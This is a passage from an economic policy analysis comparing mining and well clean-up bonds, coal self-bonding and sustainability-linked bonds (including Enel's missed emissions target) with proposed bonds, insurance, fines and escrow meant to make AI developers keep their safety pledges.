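Orphan wells fell partly because firms wanted to recover their bonds and partly because firms that could not obtain a bond were removed from the market. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left altogether. Firms that closed after February 2003 had all managed to get a bond, so they were a more careful group to begin with. Both effects benefit the public, but only the incentive to recover a bond is evidence of deterrence.

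The figures for violations and blowouts are also simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the time could explain them. Boomhower checked for this by looking at the other rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002, which were mostly procedural, and at neighbouring Louisiana, which had not changed its bonds and showed no similar jump in exits or fall in orphan wells. Blowouts in Texas fell by 51% relative to Louisiana, but blowouts are rare, and the 95% range runs from about 5% to 97%. The same comparison for orphan wells is about as imprecise, because the data record few closures in Louisiana, and only the estimate for exits is much more precise.

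### Bonds worth a fraction of the clean-up

Texas reduced the number of orphan wells even though it had collected far too little in bonds to plug the wells it has. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* put the cost of cleaning up the state's wells at $37.9 billion and its bonds at $565 million, or about 1.5% of that. A company with 100 wells can cover them all with a $250,000 bond, or $2,500 per well. Plugging and cleaning up one well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*.

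Federal bonds were no better. GAO found that in 2018 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, held bonds averaging $2,122 per well. Clean-up typically cost about $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one. Of the wells that GAO could match to a bond, 99.5% had bonds too small to pay for clean-up even if every well was low-cost. Most bonds were at the legal minimum, which the government had not raised since the 1950s and 1960s.

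One bond could also cover any number of wells. The minimum was $10,000 for all of an operator's wells on one lease or $25,000 for all its wells in one state, and GAO found one bond that covered 6,654 wells. Suppose an operator has 49 wells in a state, the average for a statewide bond, and each would cost $20,000 to clean up. Cleaning up all of them would cost $980,000, but the operator has put up $25,000. It can drill a fiftieth well without adding to the bond, and if it plugs 48 of the 49, it gets none of the bond back until it has dealt with the last one. GAO pointed out that a bond that grew with each new well and shrank as the operator cleaned up each old one would do more to encourage prompt work.

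In the example, an operator that could afford the clean-up would save $955,000 by abandoning all 49 wells. It is unclear how many operators do this, partly because the records are poor. The bureau listed 296 orphan wells in April 2019, but Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that campaigns against wasteful federal spending, cites an estimate of at least 15,913 on federal and tribal land at the end of 2021. Neither figure shows how many of the wells had owners that could have paid for the clean-up.

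An operator can often avoid the cost of clean-up without abandoning its wells. GAO identified 2,294 federal wells that had produced nothing since June 2008, when prices were near a record, and that nobody had cleaned up. The duty to plug a well is not clearly due as long as its owner can argue that the well might be worth reopening. Some owners may have hoped for higher prices, much as an underwater homeowner may wait for the market to recover, but GAO thought prices were unlikely ever to justify reopening the wells. An AI developer can similarly postpone an expensive duty if it runs its own tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

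The bureau could demand a larger bond from a risky operator, and its policy was to review every bond at least once every five years. In fiscal years 2016 and 2017, its offices failed to secure about 84% of the increases they proposed. Officials told GAO that it was hard to get more money from firms already in financial trouble. Regulators who wait for signs of danger before asking for more collateral tend to ask when the firm can't supply it.

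### The increase of 2024 and the plan to reverse it

In April 2024 the bureau raised the minimum for a lease bond from $10,000 to $150,000 and for a statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000. It also abolished nationwide bonds, which had let a company cover all its federal wells for as little as $150,000. By then the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and provided $671 per well, according to bureau figures that Taxpayers for Common Sense quotes.

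The table divides each minimum by the average number of wells that GAO found on a bond of that type in 2018. The bureau estimates that clean-up costs an average of $71,000 per well.

| Type of bond | Average wells covered | Old minimum per well | 2024 minimum per well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 10 | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| One state | 49 | $510 | $10,200 |

Even at the higher minimums, a lease bond would cover only about a fifth of the average clean-up cost, and a statewide bond about a seventh.

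Operators may never have to meet the 2024 minimum bond amounts. In *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*, the Bureau of Land Management gave holders of statewide bonds another year to comply, until 22 June 2027, which was already the deadline for lease bonds. In June 2026 it proposed returning to minimums of $10,000 and $25,000 and asked whether it should bring back nationwide bonds. The public had until 24 August to comment. Groetzinger (2026), in *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*, counted 15,822 comments, 99.5% of which opposed the proposal. The count comes from a conservation group, and people who comment on such rules are not a cross-section of the public. Bolster (2026), in *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned*, reported in September that Wyoming ranchers also objected to the lower bonds.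 The 2024 minimums remain in the regulations unless a final rule replaces them.

The case for lowering bonds is that bonds tie up money companies could use to drill. The Bureau of Land Management's proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), argues that insurers ask small operators for high premiums and a lot of collateral, and that many of these operators cannot get a large bond at a reasonable price. The agency concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up, but expects its regular reviews to catch risky operators. It has tightened those reviews since GAO's report, but the earlier ones mostly failed, and the new ones would have to succeed with firms that are short of money.

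Western Organization of Resource Councils' *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision Could Devastate Parts of the Rural West* quotes the bureau's estimate that the change would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, at a cost of $1.3 million to $3.0 million to the bureau and the public. The estimated savings exceed the costs, but these figures leave out the harm from slower clean-up. The bureau expects 1,440 to 2,400 days of added delay a year and does not put a dollar value on it. Bonds cost careful small operators money as well as careless ones.

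### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Some coal companies avoided posting collateral. The federal surface mining law of 1977 lets states accept a company's own promise to pay, known as a self-bond, if the company has a history of solvency and passes financial tests. A self-bond requires neither cash nor an insurer, which saves a large company millions of dollars a year in premiums. But it leaves the state with only a claim on the company and no collateral to seize if the company can't pay, which is the risk a bond is meant to cover.

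The largest US coal producers relied heavily on self-bonds, especially in Wyoming. In 2011 Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy each borrowed heavily to buy a competitor. Coal prices then fell, and the companies lost much of their market to cheap natural gas. Peabody kept passing the financial tests by using the accounts of a subsidiary that looked healthier than the indebted parent company.

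In May 2015 Wyoming's regulators told Alpha that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August without replacing them. Arch filed in January 2016 and Peabody in April. The state could have tried to close the mines, but that would have eliminated thousands of jobs and cut off the revenue that was supposed to pay for the clean-up. It settled for the right to be paid ahead of most other creditors, up to $61 million from Alpha and $75 million from Arch. Each amount was roughly 15% of the company's self-bonds, which totaled about $486 million for Arch. Peabody's settlement secured about 17% of its Wyoming self-bonds.

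Wyoming did not end up paying for the clean-up. Arch and Peabody emerged from bankruptcy and replaced their self-bonds there with surety bonds. The company that bought Alpha's Wyoming mines also replaced the self-bonds on them with surety bonds. The mines were still worth operating, and operating them required a permit, which requires a bond. If coal prices had stayed low enough to close the mines for good, the state would have had little to collect.

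Self-bonding left the state at risk of widespread defaults for about two years, though they did not happen. The guarantee lost its value when the company lost its ability to do the clean-up, which is when the state would need the bond to pay.

### Why bonds are not used everywhere

Economists have long asked why governments don't require bonds for every activity that might cause damage. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1993) pointed to firms' shortage of cash, opportunism by either side, and legal restrictions on what a contract can demand. In *The Law and Economics of Reclamation Bonds*, Gerard (2000) examined how such problems affect mining.

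A shortage of cash drove small producers out of Texas. A bond large enough to deter default may exclude a firm that would have cleaned up properly but cannot raise the money. An insurer can help if it can tell which firms are reliable. If it can't, it will ask for collateral worth nearly as much as the bond, and the firm will be no better off.

A regulator that holds a valuable bond may invent a reason to keep it, like the hostage-taker in Williamson's story of the king's daughters. A firm that expects this has less reason to clean up, since it might lose the bond anyway. Regulators are less tempted to keep clean-up bonds because they would also have to deal with the site, and the clean-up may cost more than the bond. In practice, American regulators have more often been too lenient. They accepted minimums from the 1950s, failed to obtain most of the increases they asked for, and settled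 with Alpha and Arch for 15% of the guarantee. A regulator that fears bankrupting a local employer may find it very hard to take its money.

The regulator and the company can also disagree about whether the work is finished. It's easy to see whether a company has filled in a pit, but grass that grows well for two years may die in the third, and polluted water may take a decade to appear. Long waiting periods reduce the risk of returning a bond too early, but they also tie up the company's money.

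Gerard also observed that a firm may clean up even when its bond is smaller than the clean-up cost, because forfeiting the bond makes it harder to get permits and bonds for its next mine. This helps explain why so many operators with tiny bonds still plug their wells. The effect is weakest for a firm on its last site, because it won't need another permit.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Texas results are encouraging about collateral, but the firms that responded were not much like frontier developers. Most were tiny, and many were judgment-proof before the law changed. The largest producers, which had assets to lose and records to protect, hardly reacted. A company valued at more than a trillion dollars could post almost any bond a regulator has ever required of a mine. Texas offers little evidence on whether such a company would forfeit the bond rather than keep its promise,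 because the large producers there were mostly following the rules already.

The cost of clean-up is also unusually easy to estimate. Officials in one federal field office told GAO that they assume $10 per foot of depth to plug a well, so a 6,000-foot well costs about $60,000. Nobody has a comparable rate for pausing a training run, because the cost depends on what competitors do in the meantime and could grow tenfold while the deposit sits in an account.

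If a mining company abandons a fully bonded site, the state uses the forfeited bond to hire a contractor, and the public gets roughly the clean-up it was promised. If an AI developer breaks a pledge to pause, no one else can carry out the pause for it. The forfeited deposit might pay for safety research or compensate someone, but the model would already exist. A deposit on a pause pledge therefore has to deter default, because unlike a clean-up bond, it can't provide what was promised once the developer has defaulted.

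The practical lessons apply better to AI pledges. A developer should post its deposit while it has plenty of money and the pledge is far from binding, because a regulator that waits until the pledge is about to bind will be in the same position as the officials who asked failing drillers for more collateral. Each promise needs its own amount. If one deposit covered a whole safety framework, a developer that decided to break its most expensive promise would lose the deposit and have no further financial reason to keep the others. Staged release would suit promises that take years to carry out, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power. The company could have recovered part of a deposit for each year in which it delivered the agreed share.

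Self-bonding shows the risk of letting a developer pledge its own shares. Coal companies' guarantees became worthless as the companies failed, so they gave no protection against default by a company that could not pay for clean-up. A developer's shares might instead rise in value when it defaults. If investors welcomed its decision to break a pause pledge and release a powerful model, it would forfeit more valuable shares, but the rest of the company would also be worth more, so the loss would be easier to bear.

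## Company bonds that cost more when a climate target is missed

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond borrows from investors, promises to meet a target, such as cutting its carbon emissions by a certain year, and agrees to pay a higher interest rate if it fails. No law requires the target, and the company chooses its own penalty, whereas regulators set the size of a mining company's clean-up bond. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, counted 722 of these bonds, worth $273 billion, issued between 2018 and March 2024. They are the closest working example of a company staking money on a voluntary promise, as an AI developer would with a deposit on a safety pledge.

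### How the bonds work

The company picks a measurable quantity, a target for it and a date. After that date an outside firm verifies the result, and if the company has missed the target, the interest rate rises for the rest of the bond's life. The company can usually spend the borrowed money on anything, whereas the proceeds of a green bond must go to environmental projects.

The usual increase in the interest rate is 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point, which costs the company an extra $2.5 million a year on a $1 billion bond. Feldhütter and colleagues found this increase in 220 of the 427 bonds whose penalty was a simple rise in the rate. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* notes that there is no clear rationale for choosing 25 basis points.

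The company pays the higher rate only after the target date, which often falls late in the bond's life. *Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) examined 145 bonds that lasted 7.1 years on average, and the higher rate could apply for only about three of those years. Three years at $2.5 million a year is $7.5 million, or 0.75% of the amount borrowed. A larger rate increase may cost no more than this, as a share of the amount borrowed, if it starts later. Holcim, a cement company, agreed to pay an extra 75 basis points on €850 million if it missed a 2030 target, but the bond matures in 2031. One year of the higher rate would cost it about €6.4 million, which is also 0.75% of the amount borrowed.

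The company hands over nothing in advance, so the penalty is not strictly collateral. Like a coal company's self-bond, it is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. But a solvent company can hardly avoid paying, because the bondholders receive the money and can sue for it, so *p* in the decision rule is close to one.

Bondholders also profit when the company misses its target, because they receive the penalty. Ritchie (2026), in *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos*, reports that Barclays saw opportunities in the bonds of companies that miss their targets. Investors have good reason to check the result, but the penalty gives them no reason to want the company to meet its target.

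### Enel's missed target

Enel, an Italian electricity company, helped start this market in 2019 and became its largest corporate borrower. It promised that its power plants would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023. They emitted 160 grams, down from 229 the year before but 8% above the target, as Enel (2024) acknowledged in its sustainability report.

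In April 2024, missing the target raised the interest rate by 25 basis points on ten Enel bonds, five in euros (€5.75 billion) and five in dollars ($4.75 billion). Feldhütter and colleagues put the cost at €25 million a year, or 0.44% of Enel's interest bill. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* gives a total of about €83 million over the bonds' remaining lives. Enel (2024) reported net income of €3.4 billion for 2023, enough to cover a year's penalty with less than three days' profit.

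Enel had also tied a €13.5 billion credit line to the target, but its rate rose by only five basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). If Enel borrows the full amount, that adds €6.75 million a year in interest.

Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To save gas, the Italian government had the national grid operator maximise coal generation until the end of September 2023, and the operator required Enel's coal plants to run as much as possible. In Spain, Enel's subsidiary had asked to close its As Pontes coal plant in June 2021, but the authorities postponed the closure until the end of 2023 because the grid needed the plant. Enel wrote that it would have finished well below 148 grams without the crisis.

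### Could Enel have met the target?

Enel could not lawfully have shut the coal plants, so to that extent this was an inability default. The estimate of what would have happened without the government orders is Enel's own, but the government did issue them, and Enel could not have foreseen them when it set the target in November 2020.

Enel could in principle have made up for the coal with more renewable power. To get from 160 grams to 148 this way, it would have had to generate about 8% more electricity (160/148 = 1.08), all of it carbon-free. New wind and solar farms take years to plan and build, and Enel had less than two years between the invasion and the end of 2023. It could also have tried to sell the coal plants, which would have improved its figure, but the plants would have kept polluting under another owner.

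The penalty was too small to justify much effort in any case. By May 2023, Enel had calculated that missing the target would add about €80 million in interest over the life of the bonds (S&P Global (2023)). Aurora, a wind farm it opened in the United States in 2020, cost $450 million, about five times the penalty. A wind farm also earns money, so its net cost is much lower, but nobody would build one mainly to save €80 million. The miss looks like an inability default, and the penalty would probably not have prevented a strategic one.

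Enel did not legally default, because the bonds required it to either meet the target or pay investors more, and it paid. The people who would have benefited from lower emissions received nothing. The public would likewise receive nothing if an AI developer released a dangerous model and forfeited its deposit to its lenders.

The interest rate rose automatically, even though Enel had a good excuse. Bolton and Scharfstein's tradeoff between deterring default and punishing bad luck was easy to resolve because little money was at stake. If a miss had cost Enel €8 billion, it would surely have insisted on an exemption for wars and government orders, and lawyers would have argued over how much of the extra 12 grams the war had caused.

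### Whether the penalty changes conduct

Under the decision rule, a typical bond is a weak deterrent. A company that has borrowed $1 billion might need to spend $30 million to meet its target, and expect a miss to cost it $10 million in reputation. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to change its decision, but the usual increase of 25 basis points costs only $7.5 million over three years. The rate would have to rise by about 67 basis points.

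Feldhütter and colleagues also calculated that General Mills, an American food company, would pay an extra $2.25 million a year, on top of interest expenses of $431 million, if it missed the targets on both a bond and a loan. They judged such penalties too small to affect the company materially.

Kölbel and Lambillon suggested that some companies could profit from missing their targets. They matched each bond with an ordinary one from the same company and found that investors accepted a yield about nine basis points lower on the sustainability-linked bond. The lower yield saved the company $7.1 million on average, while the largest possible penalty averaged $4.1 million. They called the $3 million difference a "free lunch".

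That result is fragile. The nine-point difference was not statistically significant, though controlling for market conditions produced a larger one. Savings exceeded the penalty for only 64 of the 145 bonds. A bond of average size ($408 million), length and discount would save its issuer about $2.6 million, less than the penalty of $3.1 million, so a minority of bonds must account for the average gain.

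Feldhütter and colleagues also objected that the matched bonds were issued about a year and a half apart, while interest rates were changing. They instead compared market yields on the same day and found that investors gave up only one or two basis points of yield for the label. The total price advantage was smaller than the possible penalties, and they found no evidence of mispricing. Their method better removes the effect of changing interest rates, so issuers probably do not, on average, save more than they might owe in penalties. Some individual bonds may still have been overpriced. In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) built their own measure of mispricing and found that bonds it identified as overpriced later had negative returns.

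A company that intends to meet its target gains little by staking more, because investors would accept only slightly lower interest in return for a larger possible payout. If investors see a one-in-four chance of an extra 25 basis points for three of seven years, that chance is worth less than three basis points a year to them, or under $300,000 a year on a $1 billion bond. Lefournier argues in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that adjusting the size, timing or likelihood of the penalty cannot significantly lower a company's borrowing costs.

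The bonds might still influence companies through their reputations. Kölbel and Lambillon note that a target in a contract attracts more scrutiny than one that is only announced, and is costly to abandon. But in that case most of the deterrence comes from reputation (*R*), and a company could get much of the same effect by publishing a verified target with no money attached.

### Targets that companies might have met anyway

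General Mills promised to cut its emissions by 21% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.75 million tonnes to 0.59 million. That required an average cut of 0.032 million tonnes a year. Between 2018 and 2020 its emissions had fallen by an average of 0.065 million tonnes a year, so it could meet the target at half its previous pace. But all of the earlier fall came in 2019, and emissions rose again in 2020.

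Feldhütter and colleagues made similar projections for the companies in their sample. The average chance of missing a target was 39% if each company kept to its past trend, and as low as 14% if companies doubled their rate of improvement and made steadier progress. They concluded that the targets were too soft.

The 39% chance of failure is the better guide to how soft the targets were, because the 14% assumes that companies try harder after issuing the bond, which is what the bond is meant to achieve. A target exactly on the past trend would have a 50% chance of failure in such a projection, so the typical target was somewhat easier than continuing that trend. Both figures may be too low, because companies tend to make the cheapest cuts first and few had published more than several years of data.

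Later results roughly match these estimates. Bloomberg Law's *Bond Penalties Loom for Ever-Larger Group of ESG Issuers* (2024) reported that, of 19 large issuers with targets for that year, three would probably miss and four had even odds of missing. That implies about five misses, or 26%. More than 250 bonds reached their deadlines in 2025, up from roughly 24 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025). Europcar and Legrand were among the companies that disclosed misses. But an executive at PIMCO, a large bond investor, said in Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* that most bonds with a 2025 test date were on track.

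Two bonds due in 2029, both paying 0.375%, had different results in July 2026. Repsol, a Spanish energy company, missed its target, and its rate rose to 0.625% (LGT Wealth Management's *Market View*). The increase costs Repsol about €1.6 million a year on €650 million of debt. The supermarket chain Tesco kept its lower rate after scoring 68% on its greenhouse gas measure, above the required 60% (Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*). A company cutting emissions only to avoid the penalty would more likely have finished just above 60%, so Tesco probably had other reasons for its cuts or an easy target.

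Companies also choose what to measure. De Witte (2026), in *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*, notes that targets often leave out the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers, which are usually larger than the company's own.

One of Enel's newer bonds has a different weakness. In January 2024, Enel set two 2026 targets for the bond, one for emissions and one for green investment, but the interest rate rises by the same 25 basis points whether Enel misses one or both (FinancialReports). Once Enel is sure to miss one target, the bond gives it no financial reason to meet the other.

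### Repaying the bond before the penalty starts

A callable bond lets the company repay its lenders early. If it expects to miss a target, it can repay the bond before the higher rate begins, borrow the money elsewhere and avoid the penalty. GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* reports this criticism, along with the complaint that companies can change how they measure their performance. Kölbel and Lambillon found that callable bonds made up 66% of the market by value, and De Witte notes that companies can call some of them before the target date.

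The 66% counts companies that might be able to avoid the penalty by repaying early, whether or not they have done so. Repaying early can be expensive. Some bonds have a "make-whole" clause, under which a company that repays early must pay more than the market price. Early repayment is also less useful when interest rates have risen. Enel's affected euro bonds paid between zero and 0.5%, but in January 2024 it had to offer 3.875% on a new long-term bond. Replacing €1 billion of the old debt at that rate would have cost it at least €33.75 million more a year, to avoid a penalty of €2.5 million.

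The equivalent for a deposit on a safety pledge would be a developer's right to withdraw the money before the pledge fell due. Preventing this would mean requiring the developer to leave the deposit in place until the verifier had reported.

### What has happened to the market

Enel's missed target did not deter its lenders. MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB)* (2024) reported that the affected bonds outperformed by 10 to 20 basis points as investors priced in the extra interest. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg welcomed the miss as evidence that targets could be ambitious. But one investor worried that such events might weaken companies' motivation to improve, according to IPE, a publication for pension investors.

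EU sales of these bonds have nevertheless fallen by more than two-thirds since their 2021 peak. In 2025 they made up about 0.8% of the bonds sold by EU issuers, compared with 15.8% for green bonds. One reason, according to De Witte, is that a company with a demanding target has no accepted way to show that it differs from one with an easy target, so it takes a greater risk of paying the penalty for little extra recognition. After the recent misses, IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicted that companies would set "more realistic ambitions", which may mean easier targets.

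The European Commission must report by 21 December 2026 on whether to regulate the bonds. In a summary of the evidence, De Witte finds an official quality label hard to justify for now, partly because it would burden smaller companies most and others could switch to private loans.

An AI developer that designed its own deposit would have the same freedom as these borrowers. It could stake a modest sum on something it already planned to do, such as publishing a safety report, and stake nothing on the promises that are expensive to keep. Someone other than the developer would need to set the amount, or at least judge whether it was large enough to deter the developer from breaking its promises.

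### A miss that nobody disputes

Enel, its lenders and the press all agreed that the company had missed its climate target, because its emissions figure was 160 and the target was 148. It is often less clear whether a company has broken a safety pledge. OpenAI never explained how to calculate the fifth of its computing power that it had promised to safety research, and trackers could not agree on whether Z.ai had published a safety framework.

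The bonds also made the target hard to withdraw. A borrower generally cannot change a bond's terms without its lenders' consent, so when Enel adopted a new target of 125 grams for 2026, the old bonds' target of 148 grams for 2023 still applied. Anthropic owed nothing to any lender under its pledge to pause, so it could replace the pledge before it fell due.

A developer could write some safety promises in the same form. OpenAI could have named the number of chip-hours it would give to safety research each year and had an auditor check the total. A pause commitment is harder to write this way, because it takes effect only when a test finds a dangerous capability, and the developer may not yet know which test could detect it.

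## Proposed bonds and escrow for AI developers

Most proposals for putting money behind the conduct of AI developers are harm-triggered, meaning they release money only after an AI system has caused damage. A few are breach-triggered, meaning someone loses money if a developer breaks a rule or a promise, even if no harm follows. Enel's penalty worked in a similar way, because the company had to pay its lenders more when it missed its emissions target, and nobody had to prove that the extra emissions had hurt anyone. The proposals also differ in whose money is at risk.

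| Proposal | What triggers the loss | Whose money it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | A disaster defined in the bond | Investors' |
| Compulsory liability insurance | A successful claim for harm | The insurer's |
| Shared liability | Damages that the responsible developer cannot pay | Other developers' |
| Insured fine | Prohibited development | The developer's insurer's |
| Escrow | A broken commitment | That of the party that made the commitment |

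Only the escrow takes money directly from a party for breaking its promise.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster occurs, the money goes towards the insurer's claims and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. In late November 2026 the market stood at $67.6 billion, according to Artemis, a website that covers it.

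AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor similar bonds. Ordinary insurers have no long record of AI losses to set prices from, and one disaster could exceed an insurer's capital. Hedge funds and specialised investment funds might take the risk for a high enough return. But an AI disaster would probably drive down technology stocks, so these investors would lose money on the bonds just as their other holdings fell. The article suggests that some would protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

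The bond needs a precise forfeiture trigger. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system independently gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner but might not be a reliable sign of catastrophe. The bond could also pay out when AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total. That would avoid disputes over which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones' failures. The article suggests early bonds might combine these methods, for example by moving money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it once a court had confirmed liability.

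To estimate the price, the article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount, or 8% to 12%, for taking such an uncertain risk. Each year, the developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the sum covered. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

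Developers would pay less for cover if they scored well on an independent index of their safety practices. If the annual price were 10% of the cover for the safest developer and 14% for the riskiest, the safest would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover. That is far less than the $58 million that a developer gained by skipping a three-week wait in the California example. On $1 billion of cover, the saving would be $40 million a year, which could influence a decision of that size.

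However, a developer can make the world more dangerous without triggering such a bond. Some catastrophe bonds already cover cyberattacks. According to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*, the investment manager Man Group said in July 2026 that these bonds were structured to withstand the turbulence from Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that they count each event separately and pay out only above a high level of loss.

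A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let each developer define the bad outcome that would cost investors their money. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return from developers that looked dangerous or secretive. If a safe investment pays 4%, an investor who cares only about the average return will want about 6.1% from a bond with a 2% chance of losing everything (1.04/0.98), or 9.5% if the chance is 5%. Cautious investors would want more. A developer could lower the interest rate it pays by over three percentage points if it convinced investors that it had reduced the risk from 5% to 2%.

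Supporters also expect investors to penalise a developer whose trigger is too narrow or too vague. Investors may well dislike a vague trigger because they cannot judge the risk, but a narrow one suits them because they lose money only if the trigger is met. A developer could offer a lower return on a bond that covered an almost impossible event, and investors would be happy to buy it. Someone other than the investors would have to insist on a meaningful trigger, as with the easy targets in sustainability-linked bonds.

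### Insurance and shared liability

A catastrophe could cause far more damage than any of these bonds would cover. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No developer could pay damages on that scale, which makes developers judgment-proof against the worst harms. Several proposals are meant to make more money available to cover their liability.

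Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance. He was responding to plans, including a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, for private auditors to certify developers' safety. Developers would typically choose and pay these auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer, by contrast, has to pay the claims. Weil expects insurers to monitor their clients, charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, and reassess a developer that starts a new frontier training run.

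An insurer can also be judgment-proof. Weil accepts that the premium is unlikely to reflect the risk of an extreme catastrophe, because the insurer could not pay for one and so has little more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight of those risks and have courts award punitive damages after near misses. Even ordinary cover may be scarce, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help build a market for it. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

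Friedman proposes that if an AI developer causes a disaster and cannot pay for all the damage, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. If the damage were $500 billion and the developer could pay $200 billion, its competitors would divide the other $300 billion according to how risky each was. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and press them to be careful. To stop developers from relying on their rivals' money, Friedman suggests that the company that caused the disaster should normally have to exhaust its own funds first. He would estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. A developer that dropped its safety pledge but kept training models of the same size would owe the same share as before.

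Governments could also cover the largest losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal cover for extreme ones. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), the government would cover developers and charge each a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in surveys with scoring designed to reward honest answers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the US government have severe AI risks priced in advance, as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

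### Breaking a pledge without causing harm

Suppose a developer has promised to let outside testers approve a model before release, but can gain $58 million by releasing it three weeks early. If the model does no damage, the catastrophe bond pays nothing, the insurer receives no claim, and the developer's rivals owe nothing. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 would not have triggered a payment under any of these arrangements either.

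There is a reasonable case for ignoring harmless breaches. If the early release has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 million, and waiting would cost the developer far more than it would save the public. A harm trigger follows the reasoning behind efficient breach by letting a developer abandon a promise that has become pointless, as long as it pays for any damage.

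Liability for damages may not deter early release when the harm exceeds what the developer and its insurer can pay. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $160 million, well above the developer's gain from releasing the model early. But if the developer and its insurer could pay at most $500 billion, the expected payment would be only $5 million. The developer would still profit from early release, although its managers would presumably have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

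A developer that dropped a pledge could face a higher price for cover before any harm occurred. Its insurer might raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy, and Trout's government fee would rise if experts thought the risk had increased. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. With developers' money at stake, it would enforce standards and have incidents reviewed by peers. It could presumably write safety pledges into its terms and penalise members for breaking them. Still, an insurer has a financial interest only in pledges that reduce the claims it expects to pay, and a pause commitment is mainly meant to prevent disasters too large for it to cover. Members of a mutual might also agree to remove a pledge they all found expensive.

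### Fines for the breach itself

The website Extinction Bounties proposes large legal fines for developing dangerous AI, whether or not it causes harm. Developers would have to insure themselves against the fines, and each fine would go to whoever first exposed the violation. Even an intern could become rich by reporting an employer, so forbidden projects would be hard to keep secret. The proposal relies on insurance to guarantee payment, but a bond posted in advance could do the same.

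The reward would raise *p* in the decision rule, so a smaller penalty could deter a breach. It could also tempt people to make false reports or provoke a violation they could then expose.

The site would leave the definition of dangerous development "a little fuzzy", which would make the fines very hard to insure. Researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, and under this scheme each disagreement could decide a very large fine. The fines are also meant to match the potential harm. For a threat to all of humanity, they would exceed any insurer's capital, and the developer would again be unable to pay. A more practical version might impose a moderate fine for breaking a specific promise in the developer's own safety framework, and give part of it to the informant.

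### Commitments enforced by software

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses commitments that software could enforce. In one example, future AI agents that develop AI or run companies agree not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. One tool for enforcing such an agreement is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money automatically when its conditions are met. Two developers could each deposit $100 million in the contract, and whichever broke its promise first would lose its deposit.

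Software could also help when neither company wants to move first. Chan and colleagues point to assurance contracts, which work like the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where backers pay only if enough others join. If developers used one to agree on a pause, no developer's promise or deposit would take effect until every necessary rival had signed.

However, the program can act only on information it receives in digital form. It can check whether a payment has arrived, but not whether a company has secretly continued training or has adequate safeguards. Someone the developers trust would have to judge that. The program would make it harder to renegotiate after a breach, which Bolton and Scharfstein found deters default, but it would also carry out a mistaken judgement automatically.

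### Escrow between states

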